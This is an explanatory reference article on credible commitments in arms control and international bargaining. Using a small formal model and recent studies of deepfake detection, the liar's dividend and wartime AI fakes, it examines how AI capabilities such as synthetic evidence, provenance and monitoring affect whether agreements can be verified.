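# Which AI capabilities strengthen credible commitments, and which erode them

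## What makes a commitment credible?

A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others believe because the actor who makes it will later have reason to carry it out, or no choice but to do so. Economists and political scientists use the idea to explain why states, companies and other actors pass up agreements that would benefit all of them. Each side expects the other to break its word, or would be unable to tell if it did. Some AI capabilities make promises easier to check or keep, while others make this harder.

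The United States and Russia are a current example. New START, the treaty that capped their long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, leaving them without a bilateral limit on such weapons for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). They reportedly had a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but little agreement on what should follow. Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow had offered to keep the limits and that Washington wanted a "better" agreement that included China (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). At the end of September, talks had still not begun, and a Kremlin spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

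Some of this is ordinary disagreement over terms, complicated by a third country. But it is hard to explain the wider pattern by such disagreement alone. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals could in principle negotiate the outcome an arms race would give them and save the cost of the race. Yet agreements to limit arms remain rare, even though militaries took about 2.2% of world output in 2016.

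Here, a commitment is any step by which an actor limits its own later choices or makes some of them worse for itself. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Enforcement is what others do to a party once they conclude it has cheated.

Parties may be able to make an agreement or to check it without being able to do both. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), a founding text of the field by the economist Thomas Schelling, gives examples of both problems. Two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness, which leaves little to check. Someone who buys a vote in a secret election cannot see how the seller voted, so the buyer may have to pay only if the election is won, since the result is visible. A kidnapper may want to release a prisoner who would gladly promise silence, but neither can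 find a way to make the promise binding. Companies solve the same problem with what Schelling called the "right" to be sued, since a firm that no one could sue would find it hard to borrow.

Checking compliance also achieves little without enforcement. NIPP (2026), a US defence think tank, argues that American governments have been so anxious to protect the arms control process that they seldom act seriously on violations they know about. NIPP is hostile to most arms control, so its account of this history may be biased. The logic still holds, because detection alone doesn't penalise the violator.

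### Why rivals fail to strike a bargain

James Fearon set out the standard account of failed bargains in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement it produces. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1 to each, the first would win a war with probability 0.6, and each would lose 0.1 from the fighting. The first state can expect 0.5 from war and the second 0.3, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gives the first state between 0.5 and 0.7. Fearon asked what stops leaders from finding such a split.

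One obstacle to credibility is that a government knows more than its rivals about its own forces and willingness to fight, and can often gain by exaggerating them. If a state risks nothing and gives up nothing by making a statement, it will make it as readily when it is unwilling to fight as when it is willing, so the listener learns nothing. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

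States sometimes stay silent because candour would be dangerous. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan struck at once. Japanese leaders had far better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. If they had simply announced this, the Russians would have had no reason to believe them, and explaining the war plan might have ruined it.

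The other obstacle is the commitment problem, in which even fully informed parties fail to agree because one of them will later gain from breaking the deal. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings discipline many business partners, but they do not help here because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly may be killed. Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first often rules out every peaceful settlement. The powers of 1914 had lived at peace with the same weapons before that July. He thought it more plausible that this advantage shrinks the set of settlements that will hold, which leaves less room for other kinds of mistakes.

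Fearon considered preventive war more important in practice. A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and a declining state would like to believe it, but nothing forces the rising state to keep that promise once the balance has shifted. In his account, the declining state fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it expects no attack.

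Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, turned this into a general condition. Power shifts cause war under full information when they are large and fast compared with what the parties save by not fighting. For example, two patient states share a prize that yields 1 every year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.6, so fighting now is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 a year to it. Next year its chance drops to 0.3. The rising state, which would then win with probability 0.7, can insist on 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year, which leaves the declining state 0.44. Even if the rising state hands over everything this year, that cannot make up for a permanent loss, so the declining state attacks. If its chance dropped only to 0.4, peace would leave it 0.52 a year and it would not attack. In general, patient states fight when Δ(1 −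 q) > q, where Δ is the drop in the declining state's chance of winning and q is the share of the prize that fighting destroys.

Powell also argued that private information is the wrong explanation for some wars. Through the 1930s Britain and France made concessions while they were unsure what would satisfy Hitler, which fits that explanation. But war came as the British government grew more certain about him, and that certainty made a settlement look worse. Fearon had allowed for one further cause of war, disputes over things that nobody can divide. Powell treated these disputes as part of the commitment problem. Rivals could always avoid the damage of fighting by drawing lots for the prize, with odds that match their chances in war, but they have no way to make the loser accept the result.

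Better information can therefore remove the first obstacle without removing the second. It helps with a commitment problem only when it exposes cheating early enough for others to respond, or otherwise changes how much a party gains by cheating. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies both obstacles to a race for superintelligent AI and treats the commitment problem as the greater danger. Under Powell's condition, the size of that danger depends on how large and sudden an advantage such a system would give its owner, and on how much a war would destroy.

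### How actors bind themselves

An actor that would otherwise be free to go back on its word can make a commitment more credible by limiting that freedom. Schelling's essay is best known for the claim that this can also strengthen a bargainer's position. In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Saying "$16,000 is my limit" is useless, since any buyer would say it. But the buyer can make an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000, more than the house is worth to them. The seller, who can see the bet, must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

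The buyer's bet works only if the seller sees and understands it. The seller must also be unable to reach the third party, since otherwise the seller could pay a modest sum to have the buyer released. If the seller has meanwhile made a similar bet on $19,000, there is no sale. Schelling observed that neither people nor nations have a simple, universal way of binding themselves, and that most of the available methods are ambiguous or uncertain.

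*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of cost that can make a statement believable. A leader ties hands by creating a cost that arises later, and only if the leader backs down. The usual example is a public pledge that voters will punish the leader for breaking. A leader sinks costs by incurring them up front whatever happens, for instance by mobilising troops. Sinking costs doesn't change later incentives, but it works as a costly signal, an act that conveys intentions because an actor with other intentions would find it too costly. Tying hands does change later incentives, so it commits the leader as well as signalling intentions. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this raises the risk of war, and they don't bluff with either kind of signal.

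Real actions both use up resources and change the actor's later incentives. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, noted that mobilisation costs money whether or not war follows, and also improves the odds of winning a war, which makes fighting more attractive afterwards. Bluffing becomes possible again once a model includes both effects.

A stronger objection is that governments hardly ever tie their hands. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, examined the record since 1945, focusing on Cold War crises. Reiter found that every alliance treaty in the period contains language that lets a signatory stay out of a war without violating the treaty. Even the Soviet Perimeter system, often described as a doomsday machine, did not give computers the power to start a nuclear war. Leaders prefer sunk costs because these leave an exit open. Reiter limits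 the claim to commitments to go to war, where being bound to the wrong war could be ruinous, and expects governments to bind themselves more where flexibility is worth less. A promise to forgo a weapon probably falls between these two cases. It doesn't commit anyone to fight, but a government that keeps it while a rival cheats may be badly harmed, so governments probably want exits there too.

### A small model of joining and keeping a deal

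The following model is this reference's own illustration. It describes one party deciding whether to enter an agreement and whether to honour it.

- b is the party's benefit from the deal.
- g is what it gains by cheating.
- L is what it loses when the alarm sounds, that is, when monitors report it as cheating.
- p is the detection rate, the chance that the alarm sounds if the party cheats.
- f is the false alarm rate, the chance that the alarm sounds if the party complies.
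- D is the disclosure cost, the harm the party suffers from what monitoring reveals beyond its compliance.

A party that complies can expect b − fL − D. A party that cheats can expect b + g − pL − D. Complying is at least as good when

(p − f)L ≥ g.

Staying out is worth zero, so a party that means to comply joins when

b − fL − D ≥ 0.

If g = 2, L = 10, p = 0.4, f = 0.1, b = 4 and D = 1, the party joins because 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 is more than zero. It keeps the deal because 0.3 × 10 = 3 is more than the 2 it could gain by cheating, so a detection rate of only 40% is enough here. The other side must also pass both tests with its own numbers.

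The benefit b does not appear in the first inequality because a party that would enjoy it either way has no reason to comply for its sake, however large it is. The party is deterred only by what it would lose if caught, which can include the collapse of the deal. This loss, L, depends on enforcement. If the other side acted on only half of all alarms, the expected loss would fall to 5 and the party would cheat, because 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 is less than the gain from cheating. This would happen even though the inspectors were exactly as good as before. Penalties can also be too harsh, because an honest party that fears being punished after a false alarm may not join. With the other numbers fixed, L must be at least 6.7 for the party to comply and at most 30 for it to join.

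The two tests resemble those in Coe and Vaynman's formal model, where monitoring must make cheating visible enough without exposing the monitored state to attack. In their model, inspectors can miss cheating but never accuse an innocent party. The small model allows false accusations but omits much of what theirs includes.

The model treats g and L as fixed. For a party that is growing stronger, g may rise and L may fall from year to year, so that a deal it meant to keep stops being worth keeping. This is the commitment problem Powell describes, and better monitoring alone may not solve it.

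The model also assumes that the game does not repeat. Schelling imagined two donors who each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other gives the same. Each is tempted to let the other give first and then keep their own money. If they split the gifts into many small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment at a time, and the value of continued trust deters each from breaking the promise, as a penalty would. To account for this, the model would have to add that value to L.

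The parties in the model also know p, f and L, whereas real governments act on their beliefs about these values. A government that overestimates the inspectors may comply even when cheating would have benefited it. One that thinks its rival is bluffing, as German leaders did in 1914, will act as if L were close to zero.

Finally, leaders change, and a successor may value all of these quantities differently. This can make agreements more fragile, but Jane Vaynman, in a later book on arms control between adversaries, argues that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics can also make them possible. States that had relied on informal understandings hedge by writing them down, with light monitoring, while states that had expected to be deceived take a calculated risk on a deal and insist on intensive verification.

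## How can a capability be sorted as helping or harming commitments?

The small model's two tests, one for joining a deal and one for keeping it, can also be used to sort capabilities. For each capability, one can ask which of the quantities p, f, L, g and D it changes, for which party, and by how much. A capability helps a commitment if it makes the parties more willing to join or keep a deal, and harms it if it makes them less willing.

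A higher detection rate p discourages cheating but doesn't make joining more attractive to a party that intends to comply. A higher disclosure cost D discourages joining. It doesn't affect whether a party cheats afterwards, because monitoring imposes that cost on honest and dishonest parties alike. False alarms lower the value of joining, and they also weaken deterrence by narrowing the gap between how often cheats and honest parties set off the alarm. A higher g makes the deal harder to keep, while a higher L deters cheating but makes each false alarm more harmful.

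The size of the change matters because a deal can survive some damage. If only one of the earlier numbers (b = 4, g = 2, L = 10, p = 0.4, f = 0.1 and D = 1) changes, the deal holds until p falls below 0.3, f rises above 0.2, or either g or D rises above 3. A technology that cut p from 0.4 to 0.35 would not change the party's behaviour, but the same cut from 0.31 would make cheating the better option.

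The table gives a first guess at the main way each capability affects commitments. The evidence in later sections may overturn some of these guesses.

| Capability | Main route | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic evidence (AI-made images, audio, documents or data that someone presents as real) | Raises f through forged accusations; lowers p by casting doubt on genuine evidence | Harms |
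| Provenance (a checkable record of a piece of evidence's origin and edits) | Raises p and lowers f | Helps |
| Cyber attacks that are hard to trace | Lower p, because victims cannot establish who attacked | Harms |
| AI persuasion | Lowers L by weakening others' will to punish cheating | Harms |
| AI-assisted monitoring | Raises p, and may raise D | Helps if D stays low |
| Secure computation, including zero-knowledge proofs (ways to compute or prove something about secret data without revealing it) | Lowers D | Helps |
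| Lie detection | Raises p and lowers f | Helps if errors are rare |
| AI delegates (systems that negotiate or act for someone) whose workings others can inspect | Lower g by removing chances to cheat | Helps |

AI progress in general may also raise g, by letting a state that cheats arm sooner or gain more from its new weapons. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal then needs closer monitoring to hold. In their example, a state with advanced nuclear skills needs closer monitoring than a novice, because a secret weapons programme would succeed sooner. A limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden warheads would change the balance of power less.

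### Why better monitoring can prevent a deal

Suppose inspectors get wider access to a party's military sites. The detection rate rises from 0.4 to 0.8, but the inspectors also see far more that has nothing to do with the agreement, so D rises from 1 to 4. A party that joined would now lose by cheating, since (0.8 − 0.1) × 10 = 7 far exceeds the gain of 2. But an honest party would expect 4 − 1 − 4 = −1 from joining, so it stays out. It would have joined and complied under the weaker inspections.

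A smaller increase in access would have done no harm. If D rises in a straight line with p through these two cases, the party joins when p is at most about 0.67 and complies when p is at least 0.3, so any detection rate between those values works. But if cheating were worth 6 instead of 2, the party would comply only if p were at least 0.7, and no level of access would get it to both join and comply.

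Coe and Vaynman derive a similar range in their fuller model. The range has an upper limit because what the monitoring state learns from inspections may improve its prospects in a war or an arms race so much that it would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the deal. Openness thus creates a new commitment problem, because the monitoring state cannot credibly promise to ignore what it has seen. In the small model's terms, disclosure raises D for one party and g for the other.

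They also prove that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however much a state could gain by cheating. With good enough monitoring, a state that cheats gets no further ahead than it would if it armed without any deal. The agreement therefore leaves no state weaker and saves the cost of arming. This suggests that lowering D may help some agreements more than raising p. However, the proof assumes that inspections cost nothing, and it leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman expect deals to become harder to sustain as false alarms become more common.

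In Iraq, the disclosure cost was a threat to the regime's survival. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, inspectors would have had to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the Special Security Office, which both concealed weapons work and guarded Saddam. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspections at these sites, and senior American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons, so the high disclosure cost in effect produced a false alarm.

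Inspections can also undermine a state's other promises. Between the world wars, British officials resisted inspections of their forces, which would have revealed what the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised under the Treaty of Locarno to protect France from German attack, and inspections would have given France reason to doubt that promise.

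Negotiators can sometimes lower D by redesigning the inspections. The 1987 INF Treaty eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range land-based missiles. During the negotiations, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept them itself. It later proposed access to only one production plant, with a sensor to show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. American officials understood that the Soviet Union could hide some violations under this plan but judged the monitoring good enough. These cases are good evidence that governments worry about disclosure, but weaker evidence that this worry decides the outcome, since relations between Washington and Moscow also improved between the two rounds of INF talks.

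### Which technologies have resisted agreement

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) is the closest precedent for this kind of sorting. It covers 24 technologies that states have turned into weapons or weapon platforms, divided into 29 episodes because some technologies changed over time. It rates them on distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely to reach a given p when distinguishability is low, and a close look reveals more about the rest of the armed forces and the economy when integration is high, which raises D.

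Four combinations are possible:

- **Easy to distinguish, few uses.** Long-range ballistic missiles after 1970 are the main example. The technology itself put few obstacles in the way, and the superpowers agreed to limits.
- **Hard to distinguish, few uses.** The plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. States nonetheless accepted intrusive nuclear inspections, because a visit to a reactor reveals little about a country's other forces.
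- **Easy to distinguish, many uses.** Warships look different from merchant ships, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could do without inspections. Each power relied on its own intelligence. Sixteen of the 29 episodes belong here.
- **Hard to distinguish, many uses.** Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone", because monitoring close enough to catch cheating would also reveal too much. It contains biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, and space technology since 1970. The Biological Weapons Convention is the one agreement they count here, and it has serious verification problems.

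Limits on missiles became easier to verify over time, while limits on biotechnology became harder to verify. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence had located the main Soviet space facilities, but the space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States therefore asked to inspect both, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres, while the military had moved its missiles into hardened silos. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides limited missiles in the SALT I agreement of 1972.

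Biotechnology had few uses at first. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using biological weapons in war, which is easier to observe than producing them. After the revolution in molecular biology, the technology spread through the civilian economy. Many dangerous agents also have peaceful uses, and they are microscopic, so inspectors cannot count them the way they count missile silos in satellite images. A thorough search of laboratories could expose a whole industry's trade secrets.

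Coe and Vaynman credit satellites for SALT I. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American satellites could already photograph the Soviet sites in the early 1960s, but the Americans could not tell which were military. The explanations are compatible, since the Americans needed both recognisable silos and a way to see them. But if Vaynman and Volpe are right, better sensors alone help little when permitted and forbidden activities look the same. The same may be true of AI that analyses satellite images.

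The ratings deserve some caution. Vaynman and Volpe scored each technology as high or low after weighing several attributes, such as its physical appearance and how fast a civilian version can become a weapon. They already knew how most of the negotiations had ended when they made these judgements, and only five episodes fall in the dead zone. Including semiconductors and high-performance computers would have made their theory look stronger, since both would also score as hard to distinguish and widely used, and no treaty limits them. They left such technologies out because they are not weapons and because states had little to gain from mutual restraint there anyway.

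Their appendix also covers states that could not refuse inspections. After the First World War, Allied inspectors searched defeated Germany's roughly 7,000 factories. Many of the machines could serve both military and civilian production, and one firm made artillery disguised as railway work. Coe and Vaynman found that British and French officials still thought the inspections had worked. A high disclosure cost thus prevents a deal only when the party is free to stay out, which the small model assumes it is.

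### How this differs from two similar ideas

A technology's effect on the offence–defence balance, meaning how easy attacking is relative to defending, does not settle whether it helps commitments. Long-range ballistic missiles are among the most destructive offensive weapons ever built, yet they turned out to be comparatively easy to limit. A net for clearing debris from orbit has a harmless purpose, but Vaynman and Volpe point out that it closely resembles a weapon for taking down satellites. This resemblance makes a ban on such weapons harder to check.

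Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, instead list four capabilities that parties need in order to cooperate:

- understanding other parties' beliefs, incentives and abilities;
- communicating with them, despite possible mistrust and deception;
- making commitments that overcome the temptation to go back on a deal;
- building institutions, which range from informal norms to legal systems.

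These categories describe what cooperation requires, so a technology can belong to one of them without making promises more credible. A translation system improves communication and may help two parties find a more valuable deal, which raises b, but it doesn't change the temptation to cheat. Dafoe and colleagues make a similar point with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both would gain from cooperating. More understanding or communication cannot solve the dilemma, but a player can solve it by committing to cooperate if and only if the other does.

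The four capabilities also do not always favour cooperation. Understanding a rival's weaknesses and being able to commit to a threat also help with coercion.

### Why one capability can have opposite effects

The effect of a capability depends partly on who holds it. Suppose two rivals each face a detection rate of only 0.25, so both would cheat. One then acquires sensors that raise the detection rate the other faces to 0.4. The other's promise is now believable, but the owner of the sensors would still cheat, so there is no deal. If both sides had similar sensors, a deal could be possible. Dafoe and colleagues conjecture more generally that large gains in cooperative ability are usually beneficial when many parties share them, partly because gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out.

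A one-sided advantage may also tempt its owner to attack. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. Nuclear-armed submarines deter attack because they are hard to find. If only one state had the new sensors, it could more easily check a limit on its rival's submarines, but it could also hunt them in a war, so its own g would rise.

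Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral third party could avoid this problem by seeing everything but revealing only whether a state is complying, provided that both sides trust it and neither can penetrate it. The second condition failed in Iraq. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research group Forethought, proposes a similar role for secure AI systems, which could handle sensitive information without disclosing it more widely. If that worked, it would both raise p and lower D.

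Whether a capability is secret or public can also change its effect. A party that puts p at 0.25 when it is really 0.4 will cheat, and the deal may collapse when monitors catch it. It would have complied if it had known about the better monitoring. Governments still have reasons to keep such abilities secret, since a target that learns how a sensor works may learn to evade it. Coe and Vaynman cite work by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson on a related dilemma, in which a state that discloses evidence of cheating may find later cheating harder to detect. Publicity about forgery may do harm because people who know that convincing fakes are possible may doubt genuine evidence, even if nobody has faked anything.

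Finally, AI can be used to check an agreement, or it can be what the agreement limits. As a tool for checking, it could find signs of cheating in far more data than human analysts can read, but it also makes false information easier to produce. Hickey (2024) concludes in *The GPT Dilemma* that AI makes it easier on balance to tell military from civilian activity only if the better analysis outweighs the worse information. AI that improves monitoring may also be useful to the military, which can make the two roles hard to separate.

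AI looks much less promising as the thing to be limited. Vaynman and Volpe expect it to fall in the dead zone, because signs of military use would lie deep inside a system's code, and a state that opened the code to inspectors might expose many other military and commercial systems. Hickey, writing at OpenAI, agrees that general-purpose AI models are widely used and hard to distinguish, but argues that the difficulty varies with the stage of development. Among the inputs to a model, computing power offers the best chance of telling civilian from military work, although the computers that model the climate can also run military simulations. After training, the same model might serve customers or analyse intelligence, but the cost of adapting and testing it for military use may provide some warning.

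The dead-zone forecast assumes that nobody can check an AI system without learning its secrets. Vaynman and Volpe think that, if this is right, states may do better to limit how they use AI than to limit the systems themselves. Outsiders can observe behaviour with less intrusion, but they can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

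## Can agreements be checked when evidence can be fabricated?

Synthetic evidence, such as an AI-made video presented as real, can make checks on an agreement less reliable. A cheating party can dismiss genuine evidence as fake, which lowers the detection rate p, and a rival can frame a compliant party, which raises the false alarm rate f.

A fall in p and a rise in f can together break a deal that would survive either change alone. With the small model's earlier numbers (b = 4, g = 2, L = 10 and D = 1), a party still just keeps the deal if p falls to 0.3 or f rises to 0.2. If both happen, joining is still worth 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, so the party signs. But cheating now adds only (0.3 − 0.2) × 10 = 1 to its expected penalties, which is less than the gain of 2, so it cheats. Harsher penalties cannot fix this. L would have to be at least 20 to deter cheating, but an honest party would stay out if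 L were above 15, because it would be wrongly punished so often.

### How well people and software spot fakes

Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, showed people silent five-second clips of a person speaking in public, some real and the rest made by seven recent video generators. The volunteers, all students and most from technical universities, recognised 76.0% of the real clips but 52.6% of the fakes. They had caught 74.5% of the fakes in an older collection. If viewers like these were the only judges, a genuine clip of a violation would convince about 76% of them, and a forged one about 47%.

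Detection rates varied widely between generators. Viewers caught about three quarters of the fakes from two commercial systems. But when an open model, LTX 2.3, animated a still frame from the real clip, viewers took 75% of the fakes for real. That is almost the same rate as for genuine footage, so viewers could barely tell the two apart. The figure rests on only 107 answers, and a professional analyst would have sound, context and more than a few seconds to work with. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reports better results, with people recognising 72% of deepfakes and 79% of real videos. But they were equally confident about both, so their confidence is a poor guide to which videos need a second look.

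Detection software often fails on fakes from generators it was not trained on. Shykula and colleagues took nine detectors trained on an older set of manipulated faces and tested them on new clips. Each score is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so guessing scores 50%. On the new clips, no detector scored above 69.7%, and the one that had done best on another set of face fakes fell from 94.3% to 49.8%. One detector scored 13.6% on clips from the generator Grok Imagine, so it usually rated those fakes as less suspicious than real clips.

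Retraining a detector can help, but the results are unpredictable. After training on clips from one recent open generator, the best detector scored at least 93% on three of four unfamiliar commercial systems. Its score on the fourth did not improve, and training on a different open generator lowered its average. *Interpretable Deepfake Detection in Videos via Explicit Forensic Features and Temporal Modeling* (2026) reports 93.8% and 89.4% accuracy on two unfamiliar collections without retraining, but both collections date from 2021 or earlier, before the current generators existed.

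A forger can also alter a fake so that detectors miss it. *CivicBench* (2026), a test using political video, includes two detectors built to resist tampering. When each pixel was changed by at most two shades of grey, one detector caught only about 30% of the fakes and the other about 35%, on a set that included clips from recent commercial generators.

Whether a detector tends to reject real footage or miss fakes also matters. *Attribution-Guided Multimodal Deepfake Detection via Cross-Modal Forensic Fingerprints* (2026) describes one that recognised over 92% of real videos in every test except one but did poorly on fakes from unfamiliar generators. Such a tool would seldom help a cheat discredit genuine footage, but it would do little to protect an innocent party framed with a new generator.

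### Does calling true evidence fake work?

People can gain by dismissing true evidence as fake, a benefit that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the "liar's dividend". Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran the first large test of it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), with five experiments on 15,287 American adults between 2021 and 2022. Participants saw a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician called the story fake and either stressed that nobody can know what is true any more or blamed political opponents.

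When people had read about the scandal, these replies raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations compared with silence. In one experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. When people had watched the scandal on video, the replies mostly failed. Only blaming opponents raised support, by 0.14 standard deviations in a study run just after the 2022 elections, but it had no significant effect in the 2021 version. In another experiment by the same researchers, fact-checking could eliminate the gain.

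The lies did not consistently make people disbelieve the scandal. If the same holds for a government caught breaking an agreement, claiming the evidence is fake may work more by weakening the will to punish the violation than by hiding it. That would damage L as well as p.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find a liar's dividend for video. They showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, with the claim that the speaker had been drunk. The politician then either apologised or falsely called the video a deepfake. The two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 out of 7 for leadership when they lied, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised. This is a large effect, with the type of reply accounting for roughly a fifth of the variation left after allowing for which politician people saw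 (partial eta squared = 0.22).

An apology concedes that the politician was drunk, so comparing the lie with an apology makes the lie look more effective than it is. Only about a sixth of the lie's advantage came from people believing that the video was fake. The experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent, and most participants were students, who took part in early 2024. The results are decent evidence that lying works better than confessing, but they only weakly support the claim that video no longer convinces people of wrongdoing.

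The pattern reverses when someone fabricates evidence against an innocent person. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) showed 2,085 people invented sex, corruption or prejudice scandals about a politician. Fake videos substantially damaged the politician's reputation, but text-only fakes did not. Videos faked with conventional editing did as much damage as those made with AI, and journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm. So video seems harder to deny than text when it is real and more damaging when it is forged. Both effects depend on people trusting video, and that trust may fade as fakes become more common.

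These experiments used unfamiliar or retired politicians, but people judging an agreement between enemies usually have a side already. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) examined about a hundred of the most-liked comments on each of two posts about Sudan's civil war. In the first, from 2023, a politician falsely claimed that a leaked recording was AI-made, and 91.4% of the comments expressed distrust of him. The second, from 2024, carried a fake recording of the army's commander discussing an attack on civilians. Only 9.4% of the comments expressed trust in that post, but few of the objections concerned AI. Most criticized the source or disputed the story, and some commenters accepted the recording and defended what the commander supposedly said. Popular comments are a poor sample of public opinion, but people who reject a fake because they dislike its source may reject true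 evidence for the same reason.

### What fakes have changed so far

Both kinds of damage have occurred during recent attacks on Iran. After American strikes hit a school in Minab on February 28, 2026, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Some Iranian opposition accounts called it AI-generated, but Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, write that later checks confirmed it was authentic. They also describe fake emergency alerts that circulated alongside official ones during the June 2025 attacks, when Iranians were already unsure whether to believe Israeli evacuation warnings.

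Satellite images can be forged just as other photographs can. The Tehran Times, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted "before and after" pictures of an American radar in Qatar that an Iranian drone had supposedly destroyed. DW's *Fact check* (2026) found that the first picture was a real Google Earth image of a different base, in Bahrain, and the second was an AI-altered version of it. Yet Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain, and genuine satellite images showed damage there. A fake image can therefore be close to the truth, so exposing it does not rule out an attack.

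Real images became scarcer at the same time. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports that Planet Labs, a commercial satellite company, lengthened its delay on images of the region from four days to two weeks. The New York Times counted over 110 AI fakes in the first two weeks of the war. For outsiders trying to check a claim, such a delay may lower p more than any single forgery does.

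Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had trouble proving that he was alive after rumours of his death. He posted a real video from a coffee shop, but a detection tool rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, according to the Oman Observer's *What's real anymore?*. He then appeared with the American ambassador and pointed out that both men had five fingers on each hand (PolitiFact, 2026).

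In Ukraine, some fakes misrepresent who controls a town, something any ceasefire along the front line would have to settle. Bern (2026) reports in *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* that Russian sources increasingly use AI-made or AI-altered videos to claim places that Russian forces have not taken. When a Ukrainian officer filmed himself walking through a town that Moscow had claimed, Russian sources dismissed the real video as AI-generated, according to RFE/RL's *'Not AI': Ukraine Fights To Debunk Russia's Battlefield Claims*. Other fakes are meant to weaken Ukrainians' will to fight. In *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026), the site gen-ai.news describes clips that drew about 130,000 views in two weeks.

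It is hard to show that any of these fakes changed a battle, a ceasefire or a negotiation. The forgers themselves suffered the clearest consequences. The Russian command reportedly dismissed a regiment commander who had presented AI-altered videos as proof of advances, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026). In Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield, a civil case in California, a judge concluded in September 2025 that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfake testimony and threw out their case. These examples are a biased sample, though, because they cannot include forgeries that nobody detected.

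According to Schiff and colleagues, a claim that a video of Gabon's president was a deepfake helped spur a failed coup.

In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told the UN Security Council that letters about an Iraqi uranium deal with Niger were not authentic. The invasion of Iraq began less than two weeks later, although the case for war had never rested on the letters alone. One letter bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office years before, a mistake that a forger with a current language model would be less likely to make.

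### What a signature proves

An honest party can attach proof of origin to genuine material instead of relying on others to spot forgeries. A camera can do this with a secret digital key stored in a protected chip. When it takes a picture, it computes a short fingerprint of the image and details such as the time, and signs the result with the key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes even one pixel afterwards, the image no longer matches the signed fingerprint.

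Most pictures need some editing, so provenance standards also record edits. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Under it, editing software adds a signed entry listing its changes and linking to the earlier version. A certificate ties each signing key to a camera maker, software company or publisher. A viewer who trusts those certificates can trace the file back to its source.

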